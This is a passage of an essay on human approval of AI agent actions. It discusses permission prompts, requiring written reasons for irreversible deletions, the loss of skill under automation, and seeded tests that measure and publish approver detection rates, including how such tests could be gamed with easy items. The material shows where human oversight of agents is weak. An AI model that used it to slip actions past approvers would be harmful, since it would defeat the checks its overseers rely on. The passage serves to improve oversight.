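This test is only partly relevant to approval prompts. The participants recorded a choice, not their reasons, and a permission prompt is the machine's suggestion, so the approver can't easily form a view before seeing it. For a deletion, the harness could ask the user which branches they expect to lose before showing the real list. If every prompt required a written reason, users would soon just type "looks fine". Spending 20 seconds on each of 100 requests a day would also take 33 minutes. Written reasons are worth requiring for the few irreversible actions.

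Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The Polish study supports the worry behind this proposal but did not test the remedy. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failures. If approvers are similar, they should practise judgement more than typing, for example by working out what a chain of commands would do before reading the agent's description. How much practice would be enough is unknown.

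The last proposal is for organisations to publish their approvers' detection rates. Seeded tests can measure these rates, but no study has shown that publishing them makes approvers or their employers more careful. A company could also choose easy tests to get a good score, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may use data about oversight to judge their staff. The published figure should therefore describe the approval step as a whole and appear alongside the false refusal rate and examples of the test requests.

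Publication would at least give Green's proposed public review something to examine. An insurer could insert test claims whose codes don't match its list but whose patient files clearly justify the treatment. Doctors who never open the files could not tell these claims from the rest, and the insurer would know this before sending the first refusal.
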